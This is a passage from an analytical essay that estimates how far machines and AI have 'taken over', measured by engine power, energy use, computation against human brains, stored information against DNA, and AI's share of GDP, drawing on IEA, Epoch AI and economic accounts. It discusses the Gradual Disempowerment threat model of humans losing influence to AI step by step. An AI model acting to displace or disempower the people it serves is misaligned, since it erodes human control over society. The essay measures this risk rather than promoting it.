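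According to Visualizing Energy's *How the power of machines transformed the world*, a person can sustain about 75 W of physical work. At 746 W per horsepower, American factories had about 850 W of engine power per worker in 1869 and 3,600 W in 1929. Machines' share of the combined power of engines and workers was therefore about 92% in 1869 and 98% in 1929. On these figures, American factories would have passed the lower of Tyler's two takeover thresholds by 1869, four years after the Civil War.

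That is hard to believe, and Jerome gives several reasons to doubt it. Rated capacity is the power an engine could supply, which may be much more than it usually supplies. Electrification widened this gap. A factory that replaced one steam engine with many small motors could report more horsepower for the same work, because the motors rarely all ran at once. Jerome estimated that 100 horsepower of motors needed only 72 horsepower of engines to drive them.

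Power also doesn't track how much labour a machine replaces. A chute that replaces several porters may use no power. Two kinds of glass machine used about the same power, but one drew flat sheets ready for cutting, while the other drew cylinders that skilled workers then had to flatten. More than four-fifths of the workers in cotton mills tended machines or helped to keep them running, but the mills had only 5.28 horsepower per worker in 1929. Ice factories had 33.47, largely because refrigeration takes so much power.

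Jerome considered other ratios, such as the proportion of output made by machine or the proportion of workers who tend machines. These can differ widely, since a quarter of an industry's workers could make three-quarters of its output if they had much better machines than everyone else. He concluded that no single measure was adequate.

Estimates of the physical work done on farms go back to 1800. In 1950, people and animals still did about 80% of this work worldwide, and machines did about 20%. By 2012, the work done per hectare had grown nearly 4.5-fold, while food output per hectare had nearly tripled. If muscle work per hectare had stayed the same, machines would have done 82% of the total in 2012. Their real share was probably higher, because tractors had replaced many draft animals.

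Machines would have a lower share of the energy used on farms than of the work done, because muscles waste more energy. An ox has to eat even on days when it does no work, while a parked tractor burns no fuel. If machines turn 25% of their fuel into farm work, and people and oxen turn 5% of their food into it, then machines that do 20% of the work use about 5% of the energy. Feeding draft animals also took about a fifth of all American farmland in 1910, according to Visualizing Energy.

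### Twenty terawatts against bodies and plants

Galbraith and colleagues estimate that the technosphere uses about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts, of primary energy. Primary energy is energy as people first obtain it, such as the heat in coal before a power station turns some of it into electricity. The bodies of the world's 8.2 billion people use about 0.8 TW, at 100 W each. Machines' share of the combined total is therefore 96%.

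The machine share is much lower when compared with plants. Galbraith and colleagues describe 20 TW as roughly half the above-ground net primary production on land, which is the energy land plants fix by photosynthesis in their stems and leaves, minus what they use themselves. Plants therefore account for about 40 TW, and machines for about a third of the combined total. The table adds some rougher comparisons, all using 20 TW for machines.

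| Compared with | Energy (TW) | Machine share |
|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 0.8 | 96% |
| Plant growth that people use | 10 | 67% |
| Above-ground growth of land plants | 40 | 33% |
| The same, plus the energy those plants use themselves | 80 | 20% |
| All plant growth, including roots and ocean plankton | 120 | 14% |

The 10 TW figure is based on the assumption that people use about a quarter of plant growth on land, counting harvests, grazing and the growth lost when they clear land. Comparing machines with this figure is arguably fairer than comparing them with human bodies. The machines' 20 TW includes the heat that power stations waste, so the human figure should include the straw, cattle feed and spoiled crops involved in producing food. The comparison is still imperfect because some of the harvest is timber and firewood.

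The 80 TW figure assumes that plants use half of the energy they fix. It matters because the figure for human bodies consists entirely of energy that people use themselves, and net primary production excludes the energy that plants use themselves. The last row assumes that including roots and plankton brings total growth to three times the above-ground growth on land.

The energy use of animals is harder to estimate. People use about 2 W per kilogram of body mass. If the average for all animals were half that, the world's 20 Gt of animals would use 20 TW and the machine share would be 50%. But most animal mass is in insects, crustaceans and fish, whose rates vary with size and temperature, so animals could easily use a few times more or less than 20 TW.

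The 20 TW figure is also too high for machines in the usual sense. Much of it heats things, and a cooking stove or a brick kiln doesn't do physical work or process information. If half of the 20 TW went to heating, excluding that half would lower the machine share from 96% to 92% against human bodies, and from 33% to 20% against land plants.

### From fuel to useful work

Primary energy is a poor guide to what machines accomplish. Some of it is lost before it reaches a user as final energy, such as petrol in a tank or electricity at a socket. More is lost before it becomes useful energy, such as the motion of a car's wheels. Electricity's share of the world's energy also depends on the stage measured. It was 23% of final energy in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026), but it is about 18% of primary energy.

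Cleaner electricity could make machines' energy use appear to shrink. A coal plant might burn 250 units of fuel energy to produce 100 units of electricity. If solar panels replaced it and statisticians counted only the panels' output, recorded primary energy would fall by 60%, even though every machine on the grid ran as before.

Comparing the useful work done by machines with the useful work done by people avoids this problem. If machines turned just a tenth of their 20 TW into motion, they would deliver 2 TW. If every person on Earth did 75 W of physical work for eight hours a day, their combined output would average 0.2 TW, and the machine share of the total would be 91%. Most people do far less than that, and many are children or work at desks. If people averaged a tenth of that amount, the machine share would be 99%.

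The amount of material that machines move is another measure of physical work. Galbraith and colleagues estimate it at roughly 320 Gt a year, or 39 tonnes per person, and say this appears to be ten times the amount moved by all the natural processes that shape the land. Machines would then account for about 91% of the total, although rivers, glaciers and wind, rather than living things, move most of the rest.

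Moving all this material takes little energy in principle. Lifting 320 Gt by 10 metres over a year requires an average of 1 gigawatt (GW, a billion watts), or one part in 20,000 of the technosphere's power. About 40 million people working at 75 W for eight hours a day could supply that power. Real excavators and trucks use far more because they break rock, haul loads long distances and move their own weight. Even so, measuring only energy would greatly underestimate how much machines change the planet's surface.

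### Electricity for data centres

Most of the 20 TW is unrelated to AI. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, of which AI-focused centres used 155 TWh. Averaged over the year, that is 55 GW for all data centres and 18 GW for the AI-focused ones.

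AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity and 0.1% to 0.2% of its primary energy. Dividing AI's electricity use by the world's primary energy gives 0.09%, but a power station that burns fuel may need two or more units of heat for each unit of electricity, which brings the figure closer to 0.2%.

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and AI-focused ones used 50% more, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The power density of AI servers increased 11-fold between 2020 and 2025. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. A data centre's mass is therefore an increasingly poor guide to its electricity use.

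Earlier in 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, raised this to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). About three-quarters of the increase would come from AI-optimised centres. If so, average power in 2030 would be about 114 GW for all data centres and 62 GW for AI.

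*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a higher estimate than the IEA. It says AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue. By comparison, all of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. The IEA's projection is lower partly because the agency expects shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment to slow construction. The 100 GW may also be closer to peak demand than to average use, which would make the gap between the estimates smaller than it looks. The IEA's figure seems better suited to calculating a machine share because it estimates consumption, but Our World in Data notes that some people consider the agency among the most conservative forecasters of AI demand.

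A machine share has to compare machines with living things, and these percentages of electricity don't. Nearly all of the 98.5% used outside data centres also goes to things people have made, such as motors, lamps and refrigerators. If data centres' share rose from 1.5% to 3%, their computers would be using more electricity relative to other equipment, which might or might not leave people worse off.

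### Data centres and brains

The human brain is the closest living counterpart to a data centre. It uses about 20 W, so all 8.2 billion human brains together use about 164 GW. The table compares this total with the power used by data centres and assumes the same population in 2030.

| Data centres | Average power (GW) | Machine share against brains |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused, 2025 | 18 | 10% |
| All, 2025 | 55 | 25% |
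| AI-focused, 2030 (projected) | 62 | 27% |
| All, 2030 (projected) | 114 | 41% |

The share of AI-focused centres is projected to rise from 10% to 27% in the five years to 2030. That would be much faster than any change in the shares by mass or cost, but the projection depends on equipment that nobody has installed yet.

The levels are less reliable than the trend, because the table compares whole data centres with brains alone. Ostrovsky notes that less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips, and much of the rest goes to cooling. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 2.5 to account for everything else at a site. By that ratio, the chips in AI-focused centres used about 7 GW in 2025, and their share against brains was 4%. The alternative is to compare whole data centres with whole bodies, since a brain needs a heart and lungs as a chip needs cooling. AI's share is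 then 2%, or 18 GW against 820 GW.

The IEA figures cover data centres but not the phones and laptops on which people use AI. A billion personal computers that each drew 30 W for eight hours a day would add an average of 10 GW. A brain and a chip may also do very different amounts of computation per watt, so equal power doesn't imply equal computation.

### Why published figures disagree

The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, publishes an S&P Global estimate of about 788 TWh for data-centre use in 2025, some 60% more than the IEA's estimate. With that figure, all data centres would account for 35% of the combined energy use of data centres and human brains, instead of 25%.

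Our World in Data attributes much of the gap to cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn digital money. Mining probably used 150 to 200 TWh, which S&P includes and the IEA leaves out. The remaining 100 to 150 TWh of the gap probably comes from differences in method. S&P starts from installed capacity and assumes how much of the time it is in use, while the IEA tries to estimate the equipment's consumption more directly. Neither explains its method in much detail. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* describes its own estimates of present consumption as substantially uncertain.

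The right estimate depends partly on the question. Mining computers are machines by any reasonable definition, so they belong in a comparison between machines and people, but not in a measure of AI.

Jerome's distinction between capacity and use is also still necessary. The world's data centres have a capacity of 120 GW, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*, which cites a Guardian report on the IEA. That is more than twice their average use in 2025. Even if use grew by another 17% in 2026, it would be only a little over half of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, while AI-focused centres used an average of 18 GW that year. Part of the difference is because many of those chips went into service late in the year.

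Two figures can also be similar but measure different things. The IEA has tracked 93 purpose-built AI data centres and put their potential capacity at 17 GW in September 2026. The 18 GW for AI-focused centres in 2025 is the average consumption of the whole category, not the capacity of selected sites, so neither figure confirms the other.

The choice of denominator makes less difference. The world consumed 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, and generated 32,402 TWh, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). Part of the difference is electricity lost in power lines or used by power stations themselves. Data centres used 1.7% of the electricity consumed, or 1.5% of the electricity generated.

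Location makes far more difference to the share of electricity that data centres use. The share is about 5% in the United States, over 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. These figures matter to people who depend on the local grid. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the grids can now support. But a high local share doesn't show that machines have gone further in replacing people there. An Irish data centre can serve customers in other countries, and if its owner moved it to Norway, the Irish share would fall even if people in Ireland used computers just as much.

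### More output from each watt

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling by at least a factor of ten each year. Replacing all the world's conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would now take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of the energy data centres consume.

If each task took a tenth of the energy and people kept using AI for the same mix of tasks, a 50% rise in electricity use would mean 15 times as many tasks. The number of tasks has probably grown less than that, because the mix has shifted towards harder tasks, which use more energy. A request that sets an AI agent to reason through a problem takes around 50 watt-hours, compared with about 0.3 for a typical ChatGPT query. Whether machines do more tasks or harder ones, their work grows faster than their electricity use. Brains don't become more efficient in this way, so even if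 machines' share of power stayed constant, they would do more and more relative to people.

AI may also change how much energy other machines use. The IEA estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%. It also estimates that using AI to run factories, buildings and other systems more efficiently could save more than 13 exajoules a year by then, if people overcome the barriers to adopting it. That is about 3,600 TWh, or 23 times the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. AI's indirect effect on energy use could therefore be much larger than its own consumption, but it isn't clear whether that effect will be an increase or a decrease.

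### Whose energy a car burns

All these comparisons assign energy to whatever consumes it, but a machine often consumes energy to do something for a person. Suppose a car burns fuel at a rate of 30 kW while carrying a 70 kg driver whose body uses 100 W. There are at least three ways to divide the total:

- By consumption, the engine burns the fuel, so the machine share is 99.7%.
- By weight, the fuel moves 1,352 kg of car and 70 kg of driver. If the driver's part of the fuel counts as human, the machine share is 95%.
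- By purpose, all the fuel is for the driver's journey, so the machine share is zero.

The last of these matches how Galbraith and colleagues sort objects. Applying the same rule to energy would assign nearly all of the technosphere's 20 TW to people. That averages about 2.4 kW per person, or 24 times what a body uses, though some people get far more than others. One can describe the same figures as machines using 24 times as much energy as people, or as people having 24 times their own power available to them.

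Counting energy by what consumes it is the better way to measure how much fuel and electricity machines need. It is a poor measure of whether machines are displacing people, because it counts all the energy used by a bus full of commuters as machine use, just as it does for an automated factory that has dismissed its staff. Counting energy by its purpose separates the two cases somewhat better, but it requires judging who benefits, and the factory still serves customers who want its products.

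Data centres make that judgement harder. Our World in Data thinks most of AI's electricity probably goes to answering requests rather than training models. Training Grok 4, a fairly large model released in 2025, took an estimated 0.31 TWh, or 0.2% of AI's electricity use for the year. But final training runs are a small part of development. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and models they never release, all of which benefit customers later, if at all.

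Even the electricity used to answer requests may not directly serve a person. If someone asks an agent to plan a holiday and it sends 50 requests to other programs, all 51 requests serve that person. If agents at two companies negotiate all night, the connection to any human wish is much weaker, though both companies presumably have human shareholders. An electricity meter can't distinguish these cases, so separating them would require records of who made each request and why.

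## Computation and stored information

Electricity use understates how fast machines' work is growing, but counting the computing itself avoids this. Researchers usually count the operations a machine can carry out per second. An operation is one small step, such as adding two numbers.

*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) tracks 60 technologies worldwide between 1986 and 2007, from vinyl records and X-ray film to mobile phones and supercomputers. To estimate computing capacity, it multiplies the number of each kind of computer by the typical performance of one.

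In 2007, the world's general-purpose computers, such as PCs, servers, phones and game consoles, could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second. The total had grown by 58% a year since 1986, doubling about every 18 months. A human brain produces at most about 10^17 nerve impulses per second. If one instruction counts as one nerve impulse, all these computers matched 64 people, and the machines' share of computation, counted alongside the 6.7 billion people then alive, was about one part in 100 million. *How much information is there in the world?* (Wu, 2011), a press release from Hilbert's university, compares the same computers to a single brain. It claims a match only to a general order of magnitude, but a factor of 64 is nearly two orders of magnitude.

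General-purpose computers were also a small part of the total, with only 3% of the world's computing capacity in 2007, down from 41% in 1986. Most of the rest was in graphics chips, which draw the images on screens and from which today's AI chips developed. Some was in microcontrollers in cars and microwave ovens. With these included, the 2007 total was about 2 × 10^20 instructions per second, roughly the rate of nerve impulses in 2,000 people. Hilbert and López didn't try to cover every kind of specialised chip, so the true total was higher still.

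### Why the unit depends on the question

Hilbert and López warn that every choice of method depends on what the researcher wants to know. In one of their examples, four people have internet subscriptions that promise a combined 10 megabits per second. Averaged over the hours they report being online, their use comes to 0.5 megabits per second. The data that flows comes to only 0.3, because people spend much of their time online reading what has already arrived. The three figures measure available capacity, reported use and actual use.

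The same applies to computers, which are often idle. The choice of unit also matters. Hilbert and López used millions of instructions per second because statistics from the 1980s and 1990s use that unit, and they don't claim that it is better in principle. The measure favours some chip designs over others and ignores software. Halving the number of steps a program needs to do a job has the same effect as 18 months of hardware progress at the rate they found. To include such gains, they would have needed data on which algorithms the world's devices ran and how often, which nobody collects.

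The inventory excludes brains because people's capacity to think and remember has hardly changed in recent decades. That is reasonable in a study of growth, but calculating the machines' share also requires a figure for brains, in the same unit as the figure for computers.

### Counting AI chips

Epoch AI keeps a count of the chips that companies build specifically for AI, measured in H100-equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. (An 8-bit operation works on numbers stored in eight binary digits, which is imprecise but fast.) Google's TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and its older TPU v5e as about 0.2.

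In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* raised the figure for chips sold through 2025 to about 20 million. Probably only 12 to 16 million of these were running by the end of 2025, because chips take three to six months to go into service.

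Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also gives a total of 20 million, but for physical chips, regardless of how powerful they are. The two totals match only because the average chip sold so far happens to be about as powerful as an H100.

Epoch AI estimates that the stock of computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The amount added each year has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add roughly 33 million, for a total of about 53 million by the end of the year.

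Epoch AI's error ranges mostly span a factor of two. Its count doesn't subtract retired chips, but there can't be many of those, because most of the stock is under two years old. A more important limitation is that the count omits many machines in the usual sense of the word. Epoch AI's *Methodology* excludes gaming graphics cards and the chips in self-driving cars, and the count doesn't cover phones, PCs or ordinary servers. If 5 billion phones can each perform 4 × 10^12 operations per second, and 200 million gaming cards and consoles can each perform 5 × 10^13, their combined capacity is 3 × 10^22, or three-quarters that of 20 million H100s. These devices are idle far more of the time than H100s, so their share of the computing actually done is probably much smaller.

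### How many brains the chips are worth

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith's thorough report for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain does, if it had the right software. Carlsmith doesn't try to count a brain's own operations, because neurons don't multiply numbers. His main method gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, and he thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough.

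An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so 20 million of them perform 4 × 10^22. At Carlsmith's middle value, 8.2 billion brains perform the equivalent of 8.2 × 10^24, so the machine share is 0.5%. The table also gives results for the ends of his range, and for the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents that companies may have sold by the end of 2026.

| Operations per second to match one brain | People matched by 20 million H100s | Machine share, 20 million | Machine share, 50 million |
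|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 4 billion | 33% | 55% |
| 10^15 | 40 million | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 10^17 | 400,000 | 0.005% | 0.012% |

The range is wide because Carlsmith multiplies three uncertain numbers. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Each synapse carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. Imitating the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 operations. Multiplying the three low values gives 10^13 operations per second, and the three high values give 10^17.

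Better measurements could narrow the ranges for synapses and signals. The number of operations per signal is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much of a cell's chemistry matters for thinking. If a synapse only makes a signal stronger or weaker, one multiplication is enough. If its effect also depends on the timing of earlier signals and on what neighbouring synapses are doing, a computer may have to track these too.

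Other methods make the middle of the range look reasonable, though they don't settle the matter. Moravec, the roboticist whose estimate of machine evolution Tyler used, estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the work of the retina, the layer of the eye that detects light and begins to process it. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions per second. Physics also sets a loose upper limit. Erasing a bit of information at body temperature takes a minimum amount of energy, so a 20 W brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that matching a brain would take more than 10^21 operations per second. If it took 10^21, all the AI chips sold through 2025 would together match 40 people.

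The estimates for machines are much less uncertain than those for the brain, which differ by a factor of 10,000. The 4 × 10^22 figure assumes that every chip sold is running at its peak speed. If 14 million H100-equivalents were in service, working in 16-bit numbers, which halves their peak speed, and averaging 40% of that lower peak, they would perform 5.6 × 10^21 operations per second. The middle estimate of the machine share would then drop sevenfold, from 0.5% to 0.07%.

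Even a disagreement this large doesn't change the dates much, because the number of chips is growing so quickly. At Carlsmith's middle value, machines would reach 50% about four and a half years after the end of 2025 if the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, or about six years after at 2.5-fold. Using 10^17 instead would add four or five years. But these rates may not last. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and Epoch AI thinks computing can't keep growing at its recent pace for long without dramatic changes in the economy.

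### Operations are not abilities

If 10^15 operations per second counts as one brain, the general-purpose computers of 2007 already had the capacity of 6,400 brains. No program at the time could hold a sensible conversation for an hour, because the right software didn't exist. Carlsmith makes having that software a condition of his estimate, and says it may be very hard to create. A brain-equivalent is only the hardware that might be enough for a mind, so a data centre can have a great many of them and still be unable to do a clerk's work.

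The comparison also measures machines by how well they imitate brains, and measuring people on a machine's task gives a very different result. If a person can multiply two numbers in ten seconds, everyone alive could together do 820 million multiplications per second, which is less than a single phone can do. By that test, the AI chips sold through 2025 give machines a share of 99.999999999998%. Tyler's complaint that intelligence tests measure machines on human strengths therefore applies to the brain-equivalent as well. But a test of pure arithmetic would be just as unfair to people, and it would imply that calculators had taken over the world in the 1970s, which nobody believes.

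Chips and brains also use their operations for different things. Much of a brain's activity goes into seeing, moving and keeping the body running, and the calculation counts all of it as human computation. Much of the world's AI computing goes into choosing which posts and advertisements to show people, and the calculation counts a chip doing that the same as a chip designing a drug. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

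Peak operations can be a misleading measure even for comparing chips with each other. An AI agent working through a long task produces its output in small pieces, and the chips often spend more time moving data than calculating. Epoch AI has therefore built a new index that also covers memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If agents are what displaces workers, counting peak operations has left out much of the relevant growth.

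### Genes against files

Tyler's fourth option was to compare the weight of whatever carries genes with the weight of whatever carries memes. The closest published work compares amounts of information, in bits or bytes, instead of weights.

Hilbert and López found that the world's capacity to store information grew from 2.6 exabytes in 1986 to 309 exabytes in 2007, or about 25% a year. (An exabyte is 10^18 bytes, and a byte is eight bits.) They adjusted for compression, the removal of repetition from a file. A megabyte of uncompressed video from 1986 counts as a sixtieth of a megabyte, because software in 2007 could have shrunk it that far with no visible loss. If capacity has kept growing at 25% a year, it is about 2 × 10^22 bytes in 2026.

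They also estimated the information in one person's DNA. A cell has about 3 billion base pairs, each worth two bits, and they assumed 60 trillion cells in a body. That makes 4.5 × 10^22 bytes, so everything the world could store in 2007 was less than 1% of the DNA in a single person. This comparison counts every copy, but nearly all of the cells that contain DNA carry the same 750 megabytes, which would just about fit on a CD. The world's storage in 2007 could have held 400 billion genomes of that size. The number of cells is also too high for this purpose, since most cells in the body are red blood cells, which have no DNA.

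Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015) extended the count to all life in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*. They multiplied the number of cells in each major group of organisms by the typical size of its genome and got 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, give or take two-thirds. That is about 1.3 × 10^37 bytes. If all this DNA is counted as stored information, the machine share in 2026 is less than two parts in a million billion, by far the lowest share on any measure.

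Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp used the same total in *Information in the Biosphere* (2016), but they also compared digital storage with human genomes alone. One genome for each person alive came to about 10^19 bytes, and digital storage in 2014 held 500 times as much, a machine share of 99.8%. They calculated that digital storage would match all the DNA on Earth in about 110 years if it kept growing by 30% to 38% a year. That figure requires the faster rate, and at 30% it would take about 135 years. Neither is a realistic forecast, because that much storage on today's hard disks, at 20 terabytes and 670 grams each, would weigh six times as much as the Moon.

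### Whether copies count

The gap between those two results comes almost entirely from copies. A count without copies would include each species' genome once. If there are 10 million species of animals, plants and fungi, with an average of 2 billion base pairs each, their genomes would take up 5 petabytes, or about 250 hard disks. A trillion species of microbe with 5 million base pairs each would need about 60,000 more. Counted this way, the world's digital storage makes up more than 99.99% of the combined total.

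That figure is also unfair, because copies are removed from only one side. Many files are copies too, such as the same film on a million laptops. Hilbert and López removed repetition within files but not between them. They imagine putting all the world's data on one disk and keeping only one copy of each passage. Nobody can do this, so nobody knows how much would be left. If it were one byte in a thousand, the machine share would still be about 94%.

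Individual differences complicate the count for living things. No two people have quite the same genome, but a child's is mostly a rearrangement of its parents'. With the parents' genomes on file, one could reconstruct the child's from a list of roughly 70 new mutations and 70 places where the parents' chromosomes swapped sections. The list would take less than a kilobyte, compared with 750 megabytes for the whole genome.

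Whether to count copies depends on what kind of loss is the concern. Copies matter if the concern is displacement, because each bacterium and each phone takes up its own matter and energy. They matter much less if the concern is losing what evolution has produced. When the last ten members of a species die, the total amount of DNA on Earth hardly changes, but the species' genome is lost for good. That extinction would have almost no effect on a machine share that counts copies. If copies are not counted, losing half the world's forests would not change the share as long as every species survived somewhere.

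### Bits or grams

Landenmark and colleagues also put the mass of all DNA at about 50 Gt. This looks too high, because it is nearly 5% of the dry mass of life. Even bacteria, which are unusually rich in DNA, are only about 3% DNA by dry weight, and trees should contain proportionally less because they are mostly dead wood. A billion hard disks at 670 grams each would weigh 670,000 tonnes. That is 0.001% of the combined mass of disks and DNA, or perhaps 0.01% if the DNA estimate is ten times too high. Counting all 1 Gt of information devices, including books, raises the share to about 2%, using the 50 Gt estimate for DNA.

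Even the lowest of these shares is billions of times larger than the share by bytes, because hard disks are heavy for the amount of data they hold. A gram of DNA can store about 245 exabytes, so all the information the world could store in 2007 would fit in about 1.3 grams. Researchers have written digital files into synthetic DNA and read them back. If everyone stored their files this way, the world's data would weigh less than 100 grams, and the machine share by mass would fall sharply even though no files had been lost. Bits are therefore the better unit for information. Tyler's broader question about how society divides up materials can be answered in grams, but the mass of whole machines is a better measure for it.

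Neither unit separates heritable information from the rest. Most of an animal's DNA is lost when the animal dies, since only eggs and sperm pass DNA on, and most security footage is deleted without being copied. Size is also a poor guide to content. An onion's genome is about five times as long as a person's, and a minute of high-definition video takes up more space than the complete works of Shakespeare.

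Memes are also stored in brains, and estimates of how much a brain holds differ even more than estimates of how much it computes. If each of a brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses stored four bits, all human brains together would hold between 4 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^24 bytes, and machines would hold 0.5% to 5% of the combined total. The psychologist Thomas Landauer instead tested how much people could remember of what they had read, seen and heard. In 1986 he estimated that an adult retains about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. By his estimate, everyone alive remembers about 10^18 bytes in total, and machines hold 99.995% of the combined total.

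## Income, ownership and decisions

What machines earn, own and decide is closer to what people usually mean by a takeover than what they weigh, consume or compute. It is also harder to measure, because official records list nearly everything under the name of a person, company or government.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces their work and judgement, without any AI system seizing power. Labour receives about 60% of US output and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so the economy has needed people both to make things and to buy them. If AI did the work, most people would lose the income that gives companies a reason to serve them.

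To detect this, they propose measuring an AI share of GDP, separate from labour and capital. To measure control, they suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much AI systems spend unsupervised, and how wealth is divided between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people. Their cultural indicators include how much popular content AI creates and how common close relationships with AI become. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces. They don't calculate any of these measures.

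### Why AI has no line in the national accounts

One way to calculate GDP is to add up incomes: employees' pay, the profits and rents that go to owners, and taxes on production less subsidies. AI can't receive any of these. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), notes that the accounts have no line item for AI.

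Suppose an accountancy firm pays $10,000 for an AI service that does work worth $50,000. The $10,000 becomes wages and profits at the AI developer and its suppliers. The other $40,000 might become profit for the firm's partners or bonuses for its staff. If competition forces the firm to cut its fees instead, clients keep the $40,000 and it doesn't appear as anyone's income. The AI does the same work in each case, but the accounts record the $40,000 as profit, as pay or not at all.

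Statisticians can get around part of this with a satellite account, which regroups figures from many industries around one theme. SUERF's *Measuring AI's Direct Contribution to US GDP* cites two BEA examples, which put the digital economy at 10.0% of US GDP in 2022 and the marine economy at 1.8%. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), of the BEA, outline a possible account for AI production. In June 2026, the bureau's director promised to publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year. The activities covered include data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use (Arora, 2026).

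Such an account would measure an industry, including the pay of the electricians who wire its data centres. Kulveit and colleagues want to know how much income comes from AI instead of from people, so their measure would have to exclude the electricians' pay.

### Value added by AI firms

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) comes closest to a working version. It treats all the AI data centres and research labs in the United States as an island that imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. Chips don't change GDP when they arrive, because imports and investment rise by the same amount. Training a model counts as investment, as research does in ordinary GDP.

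| Component, United States, 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | +109.6 |
| Sales of AI services | +164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Staff who build and run AI services | −11.0 |
| Data-centre staff | −0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

US GDP is about $31 trillion, so AI's share of it was about 0.8% in 2025. AI GDP had grown sixfold in dollars in two years.

Several of these entries are assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey calculate total computing from electricity use and value it at the rental price of the chips. They then assume that half of it goes to research and training, that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of their computing, and that staff cost a tenth as much as that computing. Changing the markup has little effect on the result. The AI share would be 0.7% if services sold for 1.2 times the cost of their computing, and 1.0% if they sold for twice the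 cost.

All of the $251 billion belongs to the owners of chips, data centres and models, so in the official accounts it is part of capital income. If labour receives 60% of US income and taxes are ignored, capital's 40% splits into 39.2% for other capital and 0.8% for AI. This split creates Kulveit and colleagues' separate category for AI, but only by relabelling some of the income of human-owned companies.

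Company revenue seems a simpler starting point. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* reports an estimate by the research group Exponential View that generative AI brought in $110 billion over twelve months, ending the period at an annual rate of $175 billion. If world output is about $120 trillion, those figures are 0.09% and 0.15% of the total.

Adding up companies' reported sales would give a much higher total. When a customer pays $100 for a coding tool, about $60 goes to the developer of the underlying model, which passes about $30 to a cloud company for computing. The three companies report $190 of revenue in total, but the customer has spent only $100. Exponential View removes this double counting by counting only what each company keeps, which is $40, $30 and $30. The value added is less than $100, because the companies also buy electricity and other supplies from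 outside. If those cost $10, the value added is $90, some of which pays human programmers.

Revenue also misses free use of chatbots and the training of models that nobody has paid for yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose posts and advertisements, which earns them a lot of money that is counted as advertising revenue. These omissions probably explain much of why Korinek and McKelvey's total for one country is more than twice Exponential View's total for generative AI.

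Korinek and McKelvey also adjust AI GDP for quality. They estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality fell by about 94% a year. At constant 2023 prices, AI GDP reached $31.2 trillion in 2025, about as much as the whole US economy produces. That figure, like the value of today's computing at 1958 prices, is useful only as an index of growth, so the share should use current prices.

### Cost shares and lost output

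A second method is to divide work into tasks and calculate what fraction of their cost goes to AI. A third is to estimate how much output would be lost without AI. The three methods can give different results even for one small business.

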